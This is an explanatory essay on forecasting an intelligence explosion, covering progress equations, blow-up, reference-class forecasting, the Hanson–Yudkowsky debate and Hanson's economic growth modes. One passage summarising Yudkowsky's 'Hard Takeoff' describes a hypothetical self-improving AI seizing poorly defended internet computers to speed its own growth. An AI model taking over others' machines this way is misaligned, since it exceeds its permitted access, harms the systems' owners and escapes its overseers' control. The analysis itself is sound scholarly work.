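# Equations and historical analogies as ways to forecast an intelligence explosion

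## Two ways to forecast how fast AI could improve itself

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

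Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) counts the loop as recursive self-improvement even when humans still do almost all of the work. By that broad definition, it is already happening. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of a recent speed-up in progress at the AI company Anthropic.

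Good gave a reason to expect better machines but didn't say how fast they would improve. Each improvement might make the next one easier, so that the takeoff lasts months, or the easy improvements might come first, so that each round yields less than the one before and progress gradually stops. This leaves the questions of how fast progress would become if AI did AI research, and what could help anyone predict that.

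Forecasters have mostly used two methods. Some write down an equation in which the speed of progress depends on the level AI has already reached, and work out what follows from it. Others look for a past change that resembles self-improving AI, such as the evolution of the human brain or the industrial revolution, and estimate AI's speed from how fast that change happened. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about which method deserves more trust, and the disagreement continues.

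### Writing an equation for progress

A differential equation is a rule about how fast a quantity changes. Its solution gives the quantity's value at every point in time, rather than a single number like the solution to x + 2 = 5. For example, the balance of a savings account that pays 10 percent interest grows, at every moment, at a yearly rate of one tenth of its current value. Given this rule and the opening balance, anyone with some calculus can work out the balance on any later date.

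For AI the rule looks like this:

dy/dt = P(y)

Here y is the level AI has reached, t is time, and dy/dt is the speed at which that level is rising. The progress function, P(y), gives that speed for each level. This means that how fast AI improves depends only on how good it already is. That is a strong assumption, because it leaves out money, chips, electricity and the number of human researchers, unless they change in step with y.

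The forecast also depends on what y measures. Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and Ord points out that even an agreed ranking of AI systems from worst to best would not determine what number to give each system. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual chess rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Calling progress "linear" or "exponential" therefore means little unless the forecaster also specifies the scale.

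Suppose someone has chosen a scale. The most common choice for the progress function is then a power law:

P(y) = k·y^q

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent q (Ord writes it as r) sets how much a better AI speeds up further progress. When y doubles, the speed is multiplied by about 1.4 if q is 1/2, by 2 if q is 1, and by 4 if q is 2.

If k is 0.1, y starts at 1, and t is measured in years, all three cases begin at the same speed, since 1 raised to any power is 1. The solutions are y = (1 + 0.05t)² for q = 1/2, y = e^(0.1t) for q = 1, and y = 1/(1 − 0.1t) for q = 2.

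| Years from start | q = 1/2 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The effect of q is easiest to see in how long each doubling takes. With q = 1, every doubling takes about 6.9 years. This is exponential growth, in which the quantity rises by the same percentage each year, like the savings account. With q = 1/2, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6. In this case y still eventually passes any given level, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

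With q = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 10 years, and growth passes every finite level before that fixed date. Mathematicians call this blow-up, or a finite-time singularity.

Any exponent q above 1, not just 2, makes y become infinite in finite time. If y starts at 1, this happens at time 1/(k(q − 1)). With k still at 0.1, that is 20 years for q = 1.5 and 100 years for q = 1.1. If q is 1 or less, it never happens. A forecaster who knows only that q is between 0.9 and 1.5 therefore can't rule out either blow-up in 20 years or no blow-up at all.

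The word "infinite" in the table is not a prediction about machines. Under the standard interpretation, given in NYU's course notes *Blow-up* (2026), the equation must stop being a good description at some point before the blow-up date, because the real quantity cannot become infinite. After that date, the formula gives meaningless values. At 11 years, for example, it gives a level of minus 10, even though its own rule only allows the level to rise. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes in literal infinity. The serious claim, more modest but still startling, is that the curve might fit well over a large range of capability before something stops it.

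In the third year, the slowest and the fastest of the three histories differ by about 8 percent, and the first two by about 2 percent. Six years later, one has reached 10 while the others are near 2. An observer in year three with only a rough measure of AI capability could easily fail to tell them apart.

In practice the problem would be worse, because the observer would not know k either. Suppose the level in year three is 1.35. Choosing a different k for each exponent (about 0.108, 0.1 and 0.086) makes all three curves pass through that point. The curves then differ by at most 2 percent between the start and year three. Yet only the curve with q = 2 goes to infinity, between the eleventh and twelfth year.

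More years of data help only if the power law is the right kind of curve. Ord shows that if P(y) can have any shape, no finite set of measurements can settle whether blow-up will occur. That depends on P(y) at every level from the current one upward, including levels nobody has reached, so fast growth now can give way to slow growth later, or slow growth to fast. If a 1 percent rise in y has recently brought more than a 1 percent rise in speed, Ord still counts that as some evidence for an explosion, though it is limited.

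### Simulating an equation

Many equations lack the simple solutions of the three above, so forecasters simulate them instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a computer program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. The program takes the current level, uses the equation to compute the change over a short interval, adds that change, and repeats from the new level.

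For q = 2, this can be done by hand in one-year steps. The level starts at 1 and the speed is 0.1, so after a year the level is 1.1. The speed is now 0.1 × 1.1², or 0.121, so after two years the level is 1.221. After three years it is 1.37, fairly close to the exact answer of 1.43. By year nine, the hand simulation has reached only 4.29, while the exact answer is 10. In year ten, when the true solution has gone to infinity, the simulation gives 6.13, and it will go on producing finite numbers in later years. Shorter steps make the simulation more accurate before the blow-up date, but they can't help after it, because there is no solution left to approximate. *Blow up in finite time* (2024), a mathematical blog post, warns that the finite answer a numerical method returns in this situation is meaningless.

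A forecaster can avoid that kind of mistake by checking the mathematics first. The deeper limitation is that a simulation only computes the consequences of its assumptions. If the forecaster has guessed P(y) wrongly, even a flawless simulation will only show what follows from the wrong guess.

### Reasoning from past cases

An analogy compares two things to highlight how they are alike. An argument from analogy reasons that if two things share certain known features and the first has some further feature, the second probably has it too. How much support this gives varies enormously, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) show. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for the two have the same form. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other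 planets may have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does. Those similarities are real but have little to do with whether anything lives there.

Forecasters have a more disciplined version of the same idea. Suppose a couple want to know when they can move into the house they are about to build. They might list the stages (foundations, walls, roof, wiring), estimate how many weeks each will take, and get a total of nine months. This is called the inside view, which means forecasting from the causes at work in the case at hand. Or they might ask how long the last thirty houses of that size in their town took to build, and learn that most took between twelve and eighteen months. Forecasting from the record of similar cases like this is called the outside view. The thirty houses are the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar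 to the new one.

The second estimate will usually be better. The couple's list doesn't include a builder falling ill or a dispute over the drains, because they can't foresee which of many possible mishaps will happen. The other thirty houses had similar mishaps, so the estimate of twelve to eighteen months already accounts for them.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the terms "inside view" and "outside view" after an embarrassing forecast by a team Kahneman belonged to. *Beware the 'inside view'* recounts how the team, which was writing a school textbook in Israel in the 1970s, guessed that it needed about two more years. One member, who had made the same optimistic guess, knew the histories of similar teams. When Kahneman asked about them, the man realised that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight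 more years. Kahneman calls the close match with the other teams' times a fluke. He argues for the outside view on the general ground that a well-chosen class of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45 percent for rail projects, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads, and that forecasts did not become more accurate over seventy years. His remedy is to choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, find how their outcomes were spread, and place the new project within that spread. He grants two weaknesses that matter a good deal for AI. The method may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and choosing the class is harder when the technology is new.

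The probability of an event can depend on how one classifies it, a difficulty that philosophers call the reference class problem (Hájek, *The reference class problem is your problem too*). The problem is especially hard for AI because the proposed classes are so different from each other. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) lists some that people have seriously proposed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the steady improvement of computer chips, Hanson used the great accelerations of economic growth, and someone in an online discussion used "beliefs in coming of a new world", a class with a success rate of zero.

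Yudkowsky takes this scatter as a warning sign. He argues that the outside view works well on tasks like Christmas shopping, where this year's case is very like last year's, but should do worse on a case that differs from past cases more than they differ from one another. He would rather model the causes. Chips improved at a regular pace while human engineers, thinking at human speed, designed them, but that pace may not continue if the engineers themselves run on chips that keep getting faster. Hanson replies that people always have a reason why their own case is the exception, and that errors pile up quickly when they reason about details. Flyvbjerg's later *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) treats project managers' belief that their project is unique as a bias in its own right.

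### Why both methods are tempting and suspect

An equation makes its assumptions explicit and produces a curve, sometimes even a date, that other people can check. A historical comparison starts from real events rather than a guess about P(y). But AI that does its own research has few precedents, so every comparison depends on a judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement can't be settled from the historical record. Equations have a similar problem, because nobody has measured P(y) over the range that matters, from today's systems to ones far beyond human ability. The existing measurements come mostly from years in which people did nearly all of the research. Even Yudkowsky, who prefers causal models, concedes that complicated ones are hard to fit to limited data.

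## Yudkowsky's 2008 equation: self-improving AI stalls or explodes

In three blog posts from the first week of December 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a way to predict how self-improving AI would behave. He took the curve that progress had followed while people did the research and asked how it would change once the products of that research took over the work. He concluded that progress would almost certainly either stall or explode, rather than take off gradually. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts, "Recursive Self-Improvement", "Hard Takeoff" and "Sustained Strong Recursion", along with the rest of his exchange with Hanson. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the explosive case, in which an AI becomes far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours.

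### Interest spent and interest reinvested

Yudkowsky begins with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends each payment, the total received grows linearly, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner instead uses each payment to buy more bonds, the interest compounds and the total grows exponentially, because the bond's output is put back in as input.

In symbols, the spender's total is y = m·t, where m is the yearly payment. The reinvestor's total obeys dy/dt = m·y, which has the solution y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky generalised this into a recipe. Take the curve that a process follows without feedback, y = f(t), and replace it with

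dy/dt = f(y)

After the replacement, the function f maps a level to a speed instead of a date to a level, which makes it a progress function.

This is not a theorem. In the bond example, m is dollars per year in the first equation and an interest rate in the second. A bond that pays $10 a year could have an interest rate of 2 percent or 20 percent. So anyone who makes the replacement needs to explain why the same function belongs in both equations.

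Not every loop qualifies, either. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and announces that his earning power now feeds on itself. But his total earnings after t years have only gone from 100,000·t to 100,500·t, a slightly steeper straight line. Yudkowsky's test is to give the friend an extra $10,000 and see whether it makes him earn faster afterwards. It won't if he buys a $100 bond every year regardless, but it will if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, and in that case the loop is strong. Investing 0.1 percent of everything would also make a genuine loop, but one so weak that any stronger loop would easily outgrow it.

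### What the recipe does to other curves

In an exchange with Hanson under the same post, Yudkowsky applied the recipe to t², e^t and log t. The table also includes a straight line and a square root for comparison.

| Curve without feedback | Rule with feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| y = log t | dy/dt = log y | grows roughly like t·log t |
| y = √t | dy/dt = √y | grows roughly like t²/4 |
| y = t | dy/dt = y | exponential growth |
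| y = t² | dy/dt = y² | blow-up |
| y = e^t | dy/dt = e^y | blow-up |

The last of these, dy/dt = e^y, blows up in a stranger way than a power law does. If y starts at 0, then y = −ln(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. With a millionth of the time left, y is only 13.8 but is growing at a rate of a million per unit of time.

Yudkowsky's own example, the logarithm, contradicts his claim to Hanson that when returns are "sublinear" the version with feedback will be slower than the original. After 100 units of time, the original, y = log t, reaches 4.6, while the version with feedback, dy/dt = log y, reaches nearly 500 from a starting level of 2. Progress stalls only if the level starts at exactly 1, where the logarithm is zero, and the level falls if it starts below 1.

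The recipe turns y = t^a into dy/dt = y^a, which is the power law with q equal to a. A curve that bent upwards before the feedback began, like t², becomes a blow-up, while one that flattened, like √t, becomes growth that continues forever without blowing up.

### Folding the last level back into the first

A bond has one stream of income, but research has layers. Yudkowsky distinguishes five levels, each of which drives the next:

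- The metacognitive level is whatever builds the mind. For people this was natural selection, and for an AI it is at first the programmers.
- The cognitive level is the work of the mind's own circuitry.
- Metaknowledge consists of methods for finding things out, such as science.
- Knowledge is what those methods yield, such as how gravity works.
- The object level is the finished product, such as a bridge.

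In human history the chain runs one way, because the bridges engineers build don't change the design of their brains. An AI could close the chain. Suppose someone gives it the ordinary programming job of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If its own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself, which turns the object level into the metacognitive level. Yudkowsky reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites its own mind like this, and regards farming, which fed more inventors, as a different phenomenon. Ord uses the term much more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

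Yudkowsky then summarises history in two steps. Natural selection, which he treats as a roughly constant force, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, a claim that depends on his reading of human evolution. Human brains, which have hardly changed in ten thousand years, then produced technology at an exponential or slightly faster pace. He argues that if an AI uses its intelligence to improve that same intelligence, its progress should either stall or explode. A soft takeoff, in which the AI improves gradually, would happen only under "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". He admits two loopholes but thinks both are small. The curves of past progress might all change shape just beyond the range observed so far, or intelligent design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution did not.

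"Hard Takeoff" adds sudden jumps. Yudkowsky pictures an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but each later improvement also runs on all the new machines. He compares this to piling up uranium, where the atoms behave as before but a large enough pile starts a chain reaction.

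Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could describe a real AI by solving such equations. There would be too many bottlenecks, windfalls and sudden insights, and feedback would magnify each of them. So he made only qualitative predictions. One commenter objected that someone who can't predict the path can't justify calling the keyhole between stalling and exploding narrow. Yudkowsky replied that these are separate problems. An astronomer who can't predict an asteroid's exact path may still be able to estimate the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. That is a fair answer, but he still has to show that the keyhole is narrow.

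### Two programs that stopped improving

Yudkowsky had examples of self-improvement that stalls, such as an optimizing compiler. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes the resulting program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, someone can run it on its own code. The new version runs faster but makes the same changes to code as the old one, so a second pass gains nothing.

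Yudkowsky then considers a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried everything, so a faster version would try more. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster and each later pass adds a fifth of the previous gain, the total gain might rise to 24 percent after the second pass and 24.8 percent after the third, and it would never exceed 25 percent. Yampolskiy (2015) gives a similar illustration, with perhaps 20 percent from the first pass, 3 percent from the second and nothing after a few more.

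His more ambitious example was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It worked with rules of thumb, some of which proposed new rules or altered existing ones, including themselves. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. EURISKO designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. It also worked on circuit design. But its changes to itself didn't lead to enough further changes, and it stalled even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules.

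Yudkowsky's explanation is that EURISKO lacked insight, so it changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, which made its search too slow. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own theory, which had led him to his next project, a huge store of everyday knowledge named Cyc, and that Yudkowsky had not said what was wrong with that theory. There is too little evidence to decide between the two explanations. According to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a programmer's blog post, Lenat never released the source code despite requests, and his introductory paper doesn't answer even basic questions about how the program worked.

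These cases show that a self-improving program can stall when it starts out weak. Yudkowsky had no example of a program that exploded, and the cases don't rule out outcomes other than stalling or exploding.

### Why the equation allows a gradual takeoff

The intuition behind "stall or explode" comes from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. At 0.9994 the reaction dies out, and at 1.0006 it grows without limit. The compiler's factor was 0.2. If every improvement in an AI led to a fixed number of further improvements of the same size, progress would either die out or grow without limit, except at a factor of exactly 1, where it would continue at a steady rate. Even then, "stall" could be misleading, because with a factor of 0.9994 the total gain would be about 1,667 times the first improvement before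 progress stopped.

But the factor need not stay fixed, and in the equation dy/dt = f(y) it usually doesn't. Under a power law with q below 1, growth never stops and never blows up, even if q is −1 and each doubling of the level halves the speed. In that case the level grows like the square root of time, slowly but without a ceiling. So takeoff is gradual for every q below 1, and only exactly exponential growth requires a single precise value, q = 1.

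Progress stalls only if P(y) falls to zero at some level, which a power law never does. For the compiler, P(y) reaches zero at the 25 percent ceiling. Its distance from that ceiling shrinks from 5 points to 1 to 0.2, so it slows down because it is running out of things to improve. The recipe alone does not guarantee a stall, which requires a ceiling, or a blow-up, which requires q above 1.

In its simplest version, the chain of levels doesn't by itself cause an explosion. Suppose each of the five levels grows at a rate equal to the previous level raised to some power, and the last level feeds the first. The system becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the product of the five powers is above 1. If all five powers are 0.8 and all the levels start at 1, every level follows y = (1 + t/5)^5, exactly as a single level with q = 0.8 would. Each level reaches 243 after ten years but never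 becomes infinite.

The argument now depends on history. If unchanging minds produced progress that was linear or faster, the recipe puts q at 1 or above and eliminates the gradual cases. But while individual brains may have stayed the same, the number of people and the money behind them grew enormously, so history doesn't show the curve the recipe needs, which is the one a fixed body of researchers would have produced. Yudkowsky partly noticed this problem. In a postscript to "Recursive Self-Improvement", he withdrew his casual statement that human knowledge grows exponentially. Goods and resources clearly had grown that way, because people reinvested them, but he doubted that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all the time before.

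The claim is more defensible if it is about human timescales. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI should flatline or explode "from our perspective", and he counted the AI with the fifty-year plan as flatlined, even though it would go on improving. The keyhole is then a takeoff that lasts between a few months and a few decades, which is a narrow range if AI could run at almost any speed. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 took two billion steps a second. He compared a gradual takeoff to a liveable temperature, which seems normal to people even though most of the universe is far hotter or colder.

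This argument is about the constant k in the power law, not the exponent q. People do the work of improving AI until AI can take over, so the process begins at a human speed. The argument would be persuasive if an AI's pace were unrelated to ours.

### Adding the human researchers

A simple equation includes both sources of progress:

da/dt = h + r·a

Here a is the level of AI, h is how much human research adds to the speed of improvement, and r is how much each unit of AI ability adds to it (not Ord's exponent r). AI improves in a nearly straight line while r·a is much smaller than h, then gradually shifts to nearly exponential growth as r·a becomes much larger than h.

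Suppose that researchers raise the AI's level, a, by h = 1 unit a year, and that the AI raises it by a further ra units a year, where r = 0.1 and a starts at 0. After one year the level is 1.05, almost all of it from people. After 6.9 years it is 10, AI contributes as much as the researchers do, and progress is twice as fast as at the start. After twenty years the level is 64 and AI contributes 86 percent of current progress. The takeoff lasts decades, even though the returns were not adjusted to make it gradual.

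However, the result depends on the term r·a. If AI's contribution is 0.01·a² instead, it again matches the human contribution at a level of 10, this time after 7.9 years, but the level becomes infinite after 15.7 years. After five years, the level is only 5.5, compared with 6.5 under r·a. Human researchers prevent a stall for as long as they keep contributing, and they make the early phase slow, but they don't prevent a later explosion.

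The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a more general equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The speed at which intelligence rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, works through the consequences. Let I be the system's intelligence, measured in the same units as effort. Once the system does far more of the work than its makers, the equation becomes

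dI/dt = A·I/R(I)

where A is a constant and R(I) is recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and progress is a straight line. If it falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = A·I², which blows up. In general, when R(I) is I^(1 − q), this is the power law again. Recalcitrance that rises more slowly than intelligence gives yet another gradual takeoff.

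Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance resembles Yudkowsky's use of history. If a fixed team with a constant budget doubled a system's ability at regular intervals, each further unit of ability would be getting easier to add. Bostrom mentions Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a possible example. But he acknowledges that chipmakers have put increasing resources into those doublings, so Hoffman regards the case as far from clear-cut.

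Yudkowsky named outcomes that would count against him. An AI that can't handle self-modification might rise smoothly to average human ability because its programmers keep improving it. He thought this less likely than a self-driven rise, but possible, and said it would count against him "to some degree". In his view, such an AI should not continue smoothly past the smartest humans without an explosion. Nor should an AI that rewrites itself climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. So far, AI progress has been closer to the programmer-driven path. People have built each generation of systems, with growing help from the previous one. That counts somewhat against his expectations, but it doesn't yet test the outcomes he ruled out.

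### Hanson's objections and the dispute over Intel

Hanson thought that loops like this were common and usually fizzled out. His example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and its members dispersed. Hanson asked why a small AI project should do better.

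Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. An inventor might expect a word processor to make people 20 percent more productive, but if he has overestimated tenfold how much of writing is struggling with the typewriter, the real gain is 2 percent. If a team creates only 1 percent of the progress it relies on, making that part 50 percent better speeds up the whole by 0.5 percent. An AI that did all its own thinking would face neither limit.

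Hanson then complained that the meaning of "recursion" kept shifting. If it means accelerating growth, he said, it is an open question whether faster researchers would produce it. If it means a loop of factors that each help the next, such loops exist but don't always accelerate. Yudkowsky said he meant neither, and that adding a recursion means going from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). Hanson answered that a system either has that or doesn't, and asked how Engelbart could then be "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart lacked a strong and sustained loop, which is a matter of degree. He eventually said that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, and that the test is whether giving the system more computing power changes its pace tremendously or only a little. Hanson still wanted to know where "tremendous" begins, and doubted that anyone could define it outside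 a very simple model.

His other complaint was that the equation omits factors found in even the simplest standard growth models, which normally include labour and capital as well as technology. Hoffman adds one such factor by letting an AI divide its effort between improving its own software and earning money for hardware. Whether growth blows up then depends on the sum of two exponents, one for each input, rather than on the returns to software alone.

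The disagreement was most concrete about the chipmaker Intel. A commenter had argued that Moore's law was already recursive because engineers use computers to design chips. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that hardly anything would change, and that a doubling might take seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen.

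He contrasted this with engineers who are software running on the chips they design. He called the scenario wildly unrealistic, but it is the only one in which his recipe is properly justified. Let y be the time the researchers have experienced, and suppose that computer speed depends on y as it has depended on calendar time. Faster chips then give them more experienced time per calendar year, so dy/dt = e^y. Past data can't test this assumption, because people have always thought at the same speed, so years of research have always matched calendar years.

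Approximated in steps, the first doubling takes eighteen months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the blow-up comes after three years. Yudkowsky accepted that physics would prevent this. He also considered a decade, as the researchers experience it, in which chips don't improve at all. If the researchers started at human speed in 2008 and this decade began after twelve years of research, they would be running 256 times faster by then, and the decade would take two weeks on the calendar.

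Jed, a former Intel engineer who had spent two years in manufacturing process development, then replied to *Sustained Strong Recursion* that Yudkowsky was wrong about the real Intel. More computing power did speed up progress, he wrote, probably nearly in proportion. The slowest signal paths limit a chip's speed, and engineers need realistic simulations to find them. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Intel couldn't simply replace a fast processor with many old ones, because software that splits such work efficiently is hard to write and harder to change.

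When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Jed guessed that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But he assumed, conservatively, that they would not speed up work on the manufacturing process, which depends on physical experiments and limits how many transistors fit on a chip. If design and process development each took nine months, one after the other, making design a hundred times faster would cut the total from eighteen months to just over nine. That is still much longer than Yudkowsky's one month, and an almost twofold speedup is far short of an explosion.

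Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted he'd had no idea how heavily Intel depended on physical simulation. This is one engineer's estimate of a hypothetical, but it draws on experience that neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had. It also makes the chip industry hard to reconcile with the claim that feedback leads to a stall or an explosion. If faster chips substantially sped up the design of their successors, the industry contained a strong feedback loop for decades, yet Moore's law stayed roughly exponential throughout. By Jed's account, design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so harder problems absorbed the extra computing power. In case the loop was weak, Yudkowsky had suggested that the pace might be steady because Intel spent only what it took to achieve a certain percentage improvement. Either mechanism could keep a feedback loop steady without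 a lucky coincidence, though the second would last only while people controlled the spending.

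## Hanson's comparison with the farming and industrial revolutions

Hanson thought that within a century the world economy might go from doubling about every fifteen years to doubling every two weeks. He looked for earlier occasions when growth had suddenly become much faster, worked out how much faster, and assumed that the next speedup would be similar. He did this without any theory of how a mind improves itself.

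### Two million years of output

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) starts with an estimate of world output over the past two million years. Nobody kept accounts for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had used population instead. When nearly everyone lives close to subsistence, extra output mostly feeds extra people, so population is a reasonable guide to the size of the economy. For the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, De Long added estimates of income per person. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), background research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, treats De Long's series as one of only two that come close to best practice.

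Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures, which came from forty-year-old speculation, with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points, but very few come from the hunting era, which takes up more than 99 percent of the period. Those few suggest steady growth. Population doubled about every 220,000 years between the first two dates, and about every 250,000 years from then until 10,000 BC, when there were roughly 4 million people. However, three rough figures can't show whether growth was steady between those dates.

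Hanson described this history as a series of growth modes. In each mode output grows exponentially, at a rate that stays the same until a faster mode takes over. The faster mode begins as a tiny part of the economy and eventually outgrows the rest. To join an old mode with output x to a new one with output y, he used the formula

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number a sets how abrupt the transition is. If a is 1, the formula adds the two outputs. A larger a makes the transition sharper, and a value just above 0 makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

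The table gives the fitted rates. Its first row gives the growth rate of the largest animal brains since about 550 million BC, which Hanson included for reference because no economy existed before humans.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
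| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

The average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best single curve of smoothly accelerating growth.

### From six years to two weeks

Hanson projected the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (329 weeks) by the earlier speed-ups of 152, 246 and 144 gives new doubling times of about 2.2, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson gives the first as 2.1 because he worked from unrounded numbers. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67-million-fold in a year, and he expected such growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

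Hanson estimated the date of the next transition in a similar way, by assuming that each era lasts for about the same number of doublings. This put the transition in 1976 or 1996, because the industrial era had already had more doublings than the hunting or farming eras. If the industrial era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the date is 2072. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. He considered his dates less reliable than his growth rates.

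In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson gave a simpler version for general readers. He wrote that growth had sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, that the economy now doubled every 15 years or so, and that after another such change it would double in "a week to a month". These numbers are inconsistent, because 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. His range is roughly right only if the starting point is 6.3 years, the doubling time his equation gives for industry once the changeover is complete, but the economy has never grown that fast.

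### How much the past speed-ups can support

Someone applying the rule in 1700 would have had only the speed-ups of 152 and 246 to go on. Dividing the farming era's doubling time of 909 years by these gives a forecast that the new economy would double every four to six years. It came to double about every fifteen, so the forecast would have been two and a half to four times too fast. Extending the farming trend would have been wrong by a factor of 60. The forecast is good for a rule that includes nothing about steam engines or science, though it is only one success.

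Hanson tested his equations by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and projecting growth to 2000. A version that adds four exponential terms predicted that output would grow 35-fold over that period, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version, the one in the table, predicted only 22-fold. The test covered a growth mode that had already begun, which is much easier to project than a new one.

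The simpler version fits the full history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent, but it divides the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next speed-up is like one of those, the economy will double every year or every four years. The headline forecast of doubling in weeks therefore depends on choosing between two versions that fit the history nearly equally well.

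The forecast of "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" is also less precise than it looks, because it is based on very few cases. If the speed-ups are independent draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the three in the table give a standard 95 percent range of three days to eight weeks for the next doubling time. But the first of the three compares brain growth with economic growth, and Hanson concedes that these aren't directly comparable. Without it, the range runs from under an hour to twelve years. The upper end would be a slowdown from the 6.3-year doubling time that the forecast starts from.

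Growth since 2000 counts against the 6.3-year doubling time. Under the fitted equation, industry's contribution should have overtaken the older one in 2020, when the whole economy would have been growing at 5.7 percent a year. World output has grown by only about 3 to 3.5 percent a year since 2000. De Long's series also counts gains from new kinds of goods that official statistics miss, but including them would add less than a percentage point. The transition to industry may be slower than Hanson thought, or it may already be complete and the industrial mode may have a longer doubling time.

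Hanson was open about much of this. In his paper's abstract, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series didn't continue, Hanson gave that outcome a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. When the magazine printed "I expect" in the opening of his article, Hanson pointed out that he had written "may" in his last draft.

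### What would cause the next one, and who would gain

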